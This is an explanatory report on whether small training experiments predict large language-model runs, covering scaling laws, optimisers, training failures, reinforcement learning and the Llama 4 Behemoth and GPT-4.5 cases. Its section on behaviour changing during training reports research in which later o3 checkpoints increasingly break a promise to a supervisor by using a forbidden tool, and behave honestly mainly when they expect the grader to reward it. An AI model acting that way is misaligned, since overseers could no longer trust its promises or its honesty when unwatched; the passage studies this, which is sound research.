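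Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They fitted laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. They tried 128 settings at each size for pre-norm models. Post-norm models were harder to tune, so they tried more than 500 settings at each of the two smaller sizes.

When data grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The 1,535 runs together took about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters each. At the earlier estimate of $270 for such a run, they would cost only about $1,250, though the figure could be higher because small models may use the chips less efficiently.

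Pre-norm did better than post-norm over the range the researchers tested. Beyond that range, the prediction depended on what they assumed about irreducible error. When they gave each design its own irreducible error, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better. When they assumed the same irreducible error for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better close to the data, where the curves are most reliable.

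That seems a reasonable judgement, but Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer. A researcher in 2018 who had the same results but favored post-norm could have cited the other fit. The exercise shows that small experiments provide useful evidence on this kind of question. It is less convincing evidence that they would have ended the argument three years sooner. A forecast about a design choice that is still open would be a stronger test.

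### How extrapolation magnifies small errors

The crossing curves are an example of a general problem with estimating irreducible error from small runs. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on different samples of runs from models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The resulting laws agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the irreducible error varied greatly. A small model's error includes a large avoidable part as well as the irreducible part, and many combinations of the two give the same total. At very large scale the avoidable part is nearly gone, so a forecast is mostly an estimate of the irreducible error.

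Two invented laws show the size of the effect. Let x be the compute of a run, in units of the smallest run:

Law A: loss = 1.8 + 2.0 x^−0.10

Law B: loss = 2.2 + 1.6 x^−0.13

| Compute (x) | Law A | Law B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.800 | 3.800 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.389 | 3.386 | less than 0.01 |
| 100 | 3.062 | 3.079 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.802 | 2.852 | 0.05 |
| 30,000 | 2.513 | 2.619 | 0.11 |
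| 1,000,000 | 2.302 | 2.466 | 0.16 |

Up to x = 100, the two laws differ by less than 0.02. With a little noise in the measurements, a team whose experiments stopped there could not tell which law was right. At x = 1,000,000 they differ by about 0.16, enough that under law A a developer could reach law B's final loss with about a seventeenth of the compute.

If the laws describe two rival designs, their ranking also changes as x grows. Design B is very slightly better at x = 10, but design A is better from x = 100 onwards, so an engineer who ran only the smallest experiments would pick the wrong one.

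Adding a larger run remedies this. At x = 1,000 the gap has grown to 0.05, which careful measurement could detect, and the run uses a thousandth of the full run's compute. Developers therefore build scaling ladders with several steps. Lourie and colleagues also recommend a few widely separated sizes over many similar ones, because runs near the middle of the range help little in estimating the slope.

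Error bars may not reveal the problem. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in a simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers apply a scaling law to more compute than they fitted it to. The standard method assumes that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve, and neither assumption is safe far from the data.

This example makes Marin's Delphi forecast look better. Its team fitted runs spanning roughly a factor of 100 in compute and extrapolated 300 times further, which corresponds to x = 30,000 in the table. Someone who could not tell law A from law B would face an uncertainty of about 4 per cent there, but Marin's error was 0.2 per cent. The team must have measured its small runs much more precisely than the example allows, or had some luck. The later runs landed further from their forecasts, but they still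 make luck a less likely explanation for the whole record.

### From loss to useful abilities

The abilities users want from a language model, such as writing working code or answering questions correctly, are harder to forecast than its loss. An earlier paper by Lourie and others (2025) found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Researchers have seen some abilities stay near zero and then appear suddenly as models grow, others get worse, and others get worse and then recover.

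Part of the trouble comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent about 60 per cent. As the model steadily improves on each step, its test score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

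According to the Delphi model's page, test scores stay close to chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the probability that the model gives to the right answer improves steadily. A developer who looked only at scores would therefore learn almost nothing from most small experiments. Marin's engineers instead forecast in two stages. They first use a scaling law to forecast a smooth quantity, such as the probability of the right answer. They then convert it to a test score, using a curve that they fitted to a collection of other organisations' models.

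The second stage adds its own error, and it works only if the new model resembles the ones used to fit the curve. In 2023, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Someone who only wants to improve a model does not have to forecast its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or settings. A new design that reaches any given loss with less compute should therefore reach the corresponding abilities with less compute too. Lourie and colleagues checked the finding in their normalisation experiments, where pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss scored about the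 same on several easy tests.

### Changing the data

This shortcut fails when developers change the training data, because loss depends partly on how easy the text is to predict. Code, for example, is more repetitive than ordinary prose and so easier to predict. Marin's Snowball model trained on more code than the 129-billion-parameter model did, so Dial warns that Snowball's lower loss is not directly comparable.

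Lourie and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limitation of their method. They write that without a trustworthy loss or reliable scaling laws for abilities, small experiments have limited power to predict how changing the data will affect a large run. This gap is serious because choosing data is a large part of developing a model.

Developers can compare the models on fixed tests instead, and some tests are much better for this than others. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured, for each of a range of tests, how often models of 60 million to 750 million parameters rank two collections of training text in the same order as models of 1 billion parameters do. They used models that other researchers had trained on 25 collections, which gives 300 pairs to compare.

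The researchers expected two properties of a test to affect how accurately small runs predict a large one. The signal is the spread of scores across different models, measured as the gap between the best and worst scores divided by the average. The noise is how much one model's score varies between its last few saved versions, when its real ability has hardly changed. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of a one-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 saved versions.

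Neither signal nor noise alone was much use for predicting how often the small models got the order right on a given test. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, has little noise, but the models' scores on it are so close together that the ranking is still uncertain. The ratio of signal to noise was a much better predictor, accounting for about 63 per cent of the variation between tests.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each score has a random error of about one point. If one data source is truly two points better than another, a single comparison ranks them correctly about 92 per cent of the time. If it is only half a point better, that falls to about 64 per cent.

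Heineman and colleagues found ways to make small runs more likely to predict a large one correctly. Engineers can average the scores of several saved versions of a model, drop the noisiest parts of a test, or measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of counting correct answers. The researchers also used smaller models to forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. These forecasts tended to be worse on noisier tests, though the link was weaker.

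These remedies address only random error, so they don't help when a data source really is better for small models and worse for large ones, as the science-heavy mixture at Microsoft AI may have been. A billion parameters is also small for a target model, since MAI-Base-1 uses 35 times as many for each token. Heineman and colleagues point out that developers can find out how often small experiments pick the right data only by training several large models and comparing them, which most cannot afford.

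Developers rely on small experiments anyway, because they have to make choices before a large run. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin picked the data for its most recent large run. The team sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, and trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups. It then fitted a formula that estimates test scores from each group's share of the mixture, and used the formula to guide the final mixture.

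The team can learn a good deal from a thousand runs about which mixtures suit small models. The public forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run took the mixture as given, so it didn't test whether the same mixture suited a large model. Marin could match its predicted loss exactly and still have missed a better mixture. It would need a second run of the same size, with a different mixture, to find out.

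## Which results fail to carry over to full scale, and why?

### Speed-ups that shrink

An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each training step. Most developers have long used AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often reporting that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives, each tuned separately, on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, and a few of them on models with 1.2 billion.

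The speed-up is how many times as much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No optimiser's speed-up exceeded 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1. At that size the gain no longer improved the model's abilities. Averaged over ten tests, the model trained with Muon, one of the strongest newer optimisers, scored 66.98 per cent and the one trained with AdamW scored 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

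Much of the claimed advantage came from a poorly tuned baseline. Several earlier studies had compared their optimiser with AdamW at settings copied from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate, which is enough to account for a claimed twofold speedup.

Stopping runs early to save compute can also rank optimisers wrongly, because their loss curves can cross when engineers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. The ranking can change with the amount of data too. In the study, Muon was best up to about 80 training tokens per parameter, but two other optimisers overtook it at 160. MAI-Base-1's full-scale run used about 860, far more than any run in the study.

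Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the gain need not shrink. They worked out how the learning rate and other settings of Muon and two similar optimisers should change as a model grows. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings followed these rules, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

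Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Their large Muon runs may therefore have been less well tuned, which would explain part of the decline. Neither group trained a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters. Before either study appeared, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used a version of Muon for a model with a trillion parameters, but a developer's choice is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison at that size.

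A scaling ladder would have shown the decline by about 1 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues' longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters used roughly 1/4,500 of the compute of MAI-Base-1. But a team could not have determined from the ladder alone whether the idea was weak or the tuning was poor.

### Improvements that grow

The opposite mistake is to reject an idea because small models barely benefit from it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

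The efficiency gain grows with compute because the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.10 for the new design and C^−0.08 for the old one, where C is compute. To match the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25, so the efficiency gain grows as C^0.25. It therefore grows tenfold when compute increases ten-thousandfold. Over that range, an idea that saves 5 per cent of compute in a small run would cut it by a factor of more than ten in a large one, and an idea that is half as efficient as the old design in the small run would be five times as efficient in the large one.

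Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352 at that scale. This estimate is fragile because it extrapolates over a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute and depends heavily on how fast LSTMs improve. The researchers also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. The growth from 7.9 to 29 is more trustworthy because it was measured.

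A 7.9-fold gain would be easy to notice even on the smallest models. The switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann's is a better example of a gain that small experiments can miss. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes were about equally efficient at the upper end of the range Kaplan had tested, but that Hoffmann's was 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets. A direct comparison would have shown the benefit only if it went beyond Kaplan's range.

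Many other ideas gave gains that held at larger scale. The gain from Adam, the basis of AdamW, over an older optimiser stayed roughly constant with scale, as did the combined gain from four later changes to the transformer. But the gains overlapped, so multiplying the separate effects of all the changes, including the switch from LSTMs, overestimated the total improvement, predicting 21.7 times when the complete design achieved 7.9. A team can catch that error at any scale by training the combined design.

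A ladder would usually also catch a gain that grows steadily with scale. In the invented example, the 5 per cent saving would become a factor of 3.3 after a hundredfold increase in compute. But if a team tests hundreds of ideas at the smallest size and promotes only the winners, an idea that starts out worse never reaches the second step. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit them. In that case, developers would need more chips to see the full value of even a large improvement in algorithms.

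### Training that breaks down

Castle Bravo went wrong because of a reaction that had contributed almost nothing in earlier tests, and large training runs sometimes fail in a similar way. Moonshot AI's engineers found one such problem while preparing Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. A transformer calculates scores that determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. According to the team's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the largest scores soon passed 1,000 in a trial model with 9 billion active parameters. Scores that high often make the loss jump and occasionally ruin the run.

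Each score is the product of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. The engineers set a threshold of 100 and shrank the parameters that produce the queries and keys in any part of the network where scores exceeded it. If the highest score was 400, for example, they would in effect halve the queries and the keys, which brings the score down to 100. In the full-scale run, the scores stayed at the threshold until about 30 per cent of the way through the training steps, then settled below it. The loss never jumped in 15.5 trillion tokens.

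A trial with less than a third of the final model's active parameters was therefore enough to catch this fault. Recording the scores directly helped the engineers, because the scores can go wrong well before the loss does.

The developers of Trinity Large, another mixture of experts, had less warning. Their first few runs looked normal, with loss falling and tokens spread fairly evenly. Then the router, the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts, began to overload some experts and neglect others, until experts collapsed and the loss stopped falling. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes fixes that each worked for a while before the problem returned. The engineers eventually solved it by combining several changes, including a balancing method they had tried only briefly, at very small scale. Another of the changes had no effect because a bug set its strength to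 zero. Making many changes at once may rescue an expensive run, but it leaves engineers unsure which one worked, as does a nuclear test that tries many things at once.

DeepSeek's engineers saw the loss jump repeatedly while they trained the V4 series (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). When they returned to an earlier saved version of the model, the jumps came back. They traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse, so they computed the routing in advance. Because this slowed training by about 20 per cent, they did it only for a period after each jump.

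Engineers can also monitor the wrong measurement. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports "dead experts" that had stopped working properly even though the router still seemed to be sending them a healthy share of tokens. The team therefore monitored the experts as well as the router, and saw only one jump in the loss during the run.

Some breakdowns do occur in tiny models if the run is long enough. *MSign* (2026) reproduced a training collapse in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model failed after about 2,000 steps, but the smallest lasted about 30,000. A team that stopped the smallest model's run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the design was safe.

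Engineers also cannot assume that a run is safe once its early stages are over. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies one statistical test for jumps to every pretraining run in a family of models of up to 375 billion parameters. In K2-V2, an earlier model, the vast majority of jumps came in the first 40 per cent of training, but in the new model with the most similar design, only 52 per cent did. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current data push the parameters to change, gave little warning of the jumps. In the *MSign* experiments it had exploded just before each collapse, so a signal that predicts one kind of breakdown may not predict another.

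Short runs often miss rare faults, even those unrelated to model size. If the loss jumps on average once every 3 trillion tokens, a run of 100 billion tokens has about a 3 per cent chance of including a jump, while a run of 15 trillion should include about five. A ladder catches such faults reliably only if some of its runs are long as well as large, which makes them expensive. Trinity Large's developers discovered their problem in the large model itself. Still, such a breakdown usually delays a developer by days or weeks rather than ending the project, because engineers can stop the run, go back to a saved version and try again.

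### Rounding errors and leaks from later text

Other faults do damage even while the loss falls smoothly. One is rounding error. To save time and memory, engineers often store numbers in 16 bits. In a common format called FP16, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows from about 0.001 just above 1 to 1 just above 1,024 and 2 just above 2,048. If a chip keeps adding 1 to a running total, the total is correct until it reaches 2,048. FP16 cannot represent 2,049, so the chip rounds the next sum back down to 2,048, and the total never rises again. The total is therefore exact after 1,000 additions but only about a fifth of the correct value after 10,000.

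In a large run, thousands of chips each calculate a correction to the parameters, and the system adds the corrections together at every step. Code that gives the right total for a small experiment on a few chips can give a wrong one at full scale, because small corrections can be lost when they are added to a large running total. In *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, a set of flashcards, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes an early problem with GPT-4's training to this error. His claim is hearsay from someone in the field, not OpenAI's own account.

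Patel's general lesson is that "Variance can average out, but bias compounds." Over a million steps, random errors of equal size typically add up to about 1,000 times the size of one error, while errors that all point the same way add up to a million times its size.

Training a series of increasingly large models would not reveal the fault if every run used only a few chips. Engineers can find it without a large model by adding up as many numbers as the full-scale run will involve, repeating the sum at higher precision and comparing the answers. A loss forecast could also alert them to a problem, since a run with wrong totals should have a higher loss than predicted, but they would still have to locate the cause.

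Routing can introduce a different error. A language model has to predict each token using only the text before it. The simplest rule in a mixture of experts is to send each token to the experts that suit it best, but some experts may then receive far too many tokens. Expert-choice routing prevents this by giving each expert a fixed number of places and filling them with the tokens that score highest for that expert.

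Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and four successive tokens score 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The expert takes the second and fourth. The first is excluded because of the fourth, which comes later in the text, so the routing of early tokens carries information about what follows. When the finished model writes an answer, it routes the first token before the fourth exists, so the first would get a place. The model has therefore learned to rely on a signal that is absent when it is used. Dropping low-scoring tokens whenever an expert is full causes the same problem.

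Patel's flashcards link expert choice to Meta's Llama 4 and token dropping to Google's Gemini 2 Pro, again on hearsay. Meta's engineers also reportedly changed the routing of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, partway through training.

Because the leak can occur in models of every size, a team could train a series of affected models of increasing size, fit a scaling law to them and correctly forecast the large run's loss, yet still get a model that works poorly for its users. All the small tests would share a flaw, much as in the earlier hypothetical case, but here an engineer could find it using even the smallest model. The engineer would only have to feed the model text one token at a time, as in normal use, and check whether it gave the same probabilities as it did in training.

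### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have expanded this stage quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its o3 model as for o1 (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*).

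They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how to forecast the results. The measure was the pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out mathematics problems that the model gets right, which they fitted with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute, and C is the compute used. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

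For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000. For a larger mixture of experts, results up to 16,000 chip-hours predicted those at 45,000. These forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data they were fitted to, whereas Marin's pretraining forecasts extended 300 times beyond theirs. The first two forecasts also need data from the early part of the run they predict, so a developer can use one to decide whether to continue only after completing a third or half of the training.

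Researchers who rely on shorter trials can pick the wrong method. Suppose two methods both start from a pass rate of 0.2 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and makes half its gain by 1,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.65 and makes half its gain by 4,000. At 1,000 chip-hours the first leads by 0.35 to 0.29. They are equal at 5,000, and at 100,000 the second leads by 0.63 to 0.50. Khatri and colleagues saw real reversals of this kind. Training on smaller batches of problems and limiting the model to shorter answers both looked better at first and then fell behind.

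One of their experiments tested a fix for a numerical fault in which the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Using higher precision in the network's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Once the researchers had combined all their best choices, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one. A team that had tested it only on the smaller model might have removed it.

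The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve common in pretraining, to the first 50,000 chip-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the real run levelled off near 0.65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-shaped curve and a simple logarithmic one both fit the early data almost perfectly, because reaching the levelling-off often takes more compute than most researchers have. In mathematics, forecasts from both curves were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

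A useful ladder for reinforcement learning therefore needs fairly long runs. Khatri and colleagues' starting method became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. They ran their final comparisons for 16,000 chip-hours each. Even at $2 an hour, each would cost $32,000, more than a hundred times as much as the billion-parameter pretraining run described earlier. They left for future work how to predict a large model's results from a small model's. Developers would need to know this before they could use cheap small models as they do in pretraining.

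### Behaviour that changes during training

Reinforcement learning can also change why a model behaves well. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two usually produce the same behavior, because graders mostly reward what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart and applies it to four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from one o3 training run that included no safety training.

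The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint they compared, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could be finished only with that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise.

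| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was also far more sensitive to these beliefs in a second test that gave it an incentive to falsify records. Before studying honesty, the researchers had used the method on conflicts over trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

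The evidence is limited because the four checkpoints come from a single run and the trend was weaker or mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The change might have occurred because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and judged that none accounted for it. Before it was given any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87 per cent rate shown in the table. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it behave much better, which suggests that its honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

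Someone who tested only the early checkpoint would have seen the tendency but badly underestimated it. Testing saved versions throughout the run would have revealed the growth, and the developer could then have stopped or changed the training. All four checkpoints were the same size, so it is unknown whether a series of smaller models would have given an earlier warning. Højmark and colleagues' other experiments give reason for doubt, because the size of the effect in one model was a poor guide to its size in another. The experiments compared two open-weights models with versions that had learned to cheat on tests. In one measure of coding style, learning to cheat increased the effect of the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

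Quick tests are also less informative when a model tends to please graders. A model that behaves honestly because it thinks a grader is checking will pass most honesty tests, and more tests of the same kind will not expose it. Højmark and colleagues instead had to change what the models believed, which meant training 36 copies of each checkpoint for the coding-style experiments alone.

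## Does quick feedback reveal bad management before a large run fails?

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still training. Behemoth was a mixture of experts with nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Behemoth already beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and two other rival models on several mathematics and science tests, but Meta never released it.

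Meta's managers could expect the result of even a full-scale run within a few months, and the results of small-scale experiments within days. Meta's data came to more than 30 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula the full run would take about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times as much as MAI-Base-1. Meta used about 32,000 chips and got 390 trillion operations a second from each. At that rate, training would take about seven weeks without interruption, or 37 million chip-hours. That is five times the chip-hours for Scout and Maverick combined, as given in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of what Meta has published. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $74 million.

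### From announcement to reorganisation

Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April, at its first conference for AI developers, and later moved the date to June. On 15 May the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay, to the autumn or later. According to Babu (2025), in *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports*, engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it was good enough to justify a release. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, as Nusca (2025) points out in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, so outsiders learned of the missed internal deadlines only through leaks.

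In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its own first chief AI officer. On 14 July the New York Times reported that Wang and other leaders of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model, whose parameters Meta would not release (*Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025)). The newspaper's sources said that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of underwhelming internal results, and that testing stopped when the new lab opened. In BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a Meta spokesperson said that the company's position on open source was unchanged and that it had never released everything it developed. This reply does not contradict the reports of poor performance.

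Meta's April claims about Behemoth and the leaks that followed could both be accurate. Meta chose which tests to report, and it claimed the best results on mathematics only among models that answer without first reasoning at length. Some rivals already had models that did, so Behemoth could lead its category and still disappoint the people deciding whether to release it.

### SemiAnalysis's explanation

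The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from outside the company. In *Meta Superintelligence*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 11 July 2025, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) describe what they believe happened, mostly without saying how they know. They blame two design choices, as well as the training data and the way Meta ran its experiments. (Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose flashcards also mention Behemoth's routing.)

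One of the design choices was chunked attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from the tokens before it, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 32,000 tokens contains about 512 million pairs of tokens. Chunked attention cuts the text into blocks and lets a token use only earlier tokens in the same block. Blocks of 8,000 tokens reduce the number of pairs to about 128 million. But token 8,001 starts a new block, so it cannot use anything before it, even if it falls in the middle of a sentence. A common alternative, sliding-window attention, avoids these breaks by letting every token use a fixed number of the most recent ones.

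Behemoth also had some layers that attended to the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few to make up for the breaks. A model that needs 20,000 tokens to reason through a problem would cross two block boundaries. They think Meta didn't notice the damage because it lacked proper tests on long texts.

The ordinary loss would have been a poor warning sign. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, only about one token in 80 has fewer than 100 earlier tokens to draw on, so even a large error on those tokens would barely change the average. An engineer could have tested for the problem directly, with few resources, by putting a fact just before a boundary and asking a small model for it just after. But reasoning models became important only in late 2024 and early 2025, perhaps after Meta had settled the design, and engineers may not have thought to test for a use that hardly existed yet.

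The other design choice was expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens. This works badly when a finished model writes one token at a time, so developers usually finish training with token choice, in which each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. Patel and colleagues accept that switching partway through training is normal, but they believe the switch left Behemoth meaningfully worse than a model trained with token choice throughout. Meta's April announcement describes token choice in Maverick and does not mention a switch in Behemoth.

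Meta also changed its data source during the run, from public collections such as Common Crawl to pages gathered by its own web crawler. Patel and colleagues think that the new source was better in principle but that the team struggled to clean and deduplicate it because nobody had tried the process at that scale.

Duplicates are easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose every page appears ten times in the full collection, so 90 per cent of it is redundant. If engineers take a random 1 per cent of the collection, most pages in the sample will appear only once, and only about 4 per cent of the sample will be redundant. A small model trained on it would show almost no sign of trouble. Engineers could find the duplicates by comparing all the pages with one another before training, which takes a lot of processing but doesn't require training a large model.

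Patel and colleagues also fault the management of the Llama 4 team, which they say had competing research directions and no leader who decided between them. They say some design choices went into the model without proper ablations, and the scaling ladders were poorly managed as a result. Meta's executives instead blamed the team for the lack of progress, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Nusca. The two explanations place the fault at different levels of the company. Executives who had failed to appoint someone to make decisions would have a good reason to blame the team, but no public evidence settles which explanation is right.

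Meta did get some value from the run by using Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller models. It trained Maverick to predict the text itself and to match the probabilities Behemoth gave each possible next token. Patel and colleagues think this let the smaller models avoid some of Behemoth's design flaws, though Behemoth's quality still limited theirs.

### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. Three of the people who built it later described the work in a recorded discussion. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes from Deciphr AI, quotes that discussion at length. The team began planning about two years before the release and spent roughly a year preparing before training started. Hundreds of people eventually worked on the project.

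Much of that preparation went into large trial runs. The engineers started from a known stable configuration close to GPT-4's, added new features one at a time, and checked whether each one still helped as the runs grew. Hamamoto (2026) adds in *Behind GPT-4.5* that one large trial, six to nine months before the full-scale run, tested whether the model's design and the computer system worked well together. Behemoth reportedly lacked this kind of scaling ladder.

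The run still began with many unresolved problems. The engineers said this is almost always so, because waiting to fix everything would delay a project unreasonably. One problem was a series of rare crashes, as infrequent as one in every thousand training steps, along with several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the team voted on the most likely cause, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a fault in the function for adding numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. With certain data, the function read the wrong part of the computer's memory. When an engineer fixed the fault, all the symptoms disappeared. This fault is different from the rounding error that Dwarkesh Patel attributes to GPT-4.

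Small-scale experiments would hardly have revealed this bug. Suppose that a run on 10,000 chips crashes once every 1,000 steps, and that each chip is equally likely to cause the crash. An experiment on ten chips would then crash about once every million steps. If it lasted 10,000 steps, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and an engineer who saw a single crash would probably restart the job without investigating. The persistence of OpenAI's engineers mattered because they could easily have dismissed the fault.

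SemiAnalysis also describes a problem with the test data. OpenAI judged its experiments partly by how well a model predicted the company's internal code. Because this code was thought to be private, good predictions should have come from a general understanding of code. Patel and colleagues report that early results looked promising, but during the full-scale run the engineers realised that some of the internal code had been copied from public sources. The model had been trained on that code and was partly reproducing it.

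Even a little copying can badly distort such a measurement. Suppose that a tenth of the test code also appears in the training data. As models grow, the loss on new code falls from 1.0 to 0.9, while the loss on the copied part falls from 1.0 to 0.2 because larger models memorise more. The average falls to 0.83, so the improvement looks 70 per cent larger than it is. Every model in the ladder fits this trend because all are evaluated on the same faulty test. Engineers can check for copying without a training run, simply by searching the training data for passages from the test.

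In their discussion, OpenAI's engineers instead described the internal code as an excellent test because the models had not seen it. Both accounts may be true if the company had removed the copied passages by then, but SemiAnalysis is the only source for the claim of contamination.

Good preparation did not make GPT-4.5 a lasting success. The engineers said that its loss improved with scale as expected and that people liked it more than they had predicted. The blogger tmychow remembers the reception differently in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, noting that the model did worse than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper, and that OpenAI announced its withdrawal about six weeks after releasing it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI put more effort into training after pretraining for GPT-5, its next major model, because this brought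 better returns. OpenAI could learn from the trial runs whether its engineers could build the model, but not whether customers would prefer it to a much cheaper one.

### Did Meta's managers ignore cheap feedback?

If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta's managers could have learned of most of the faults cheaply. A small model could have shown the effect of chunked attention on long texts. Engineers could have switched another small model's routing method halfway through training and compared it with a model that used token choice throughout. Such experiments give feedback only if someone chooses to run them, and money was not the obstacle. At the earlier estimate of $270 for a billion-parameter run, a thousand of them would have cost less than half of one per cent of the cost of training Behemoth.

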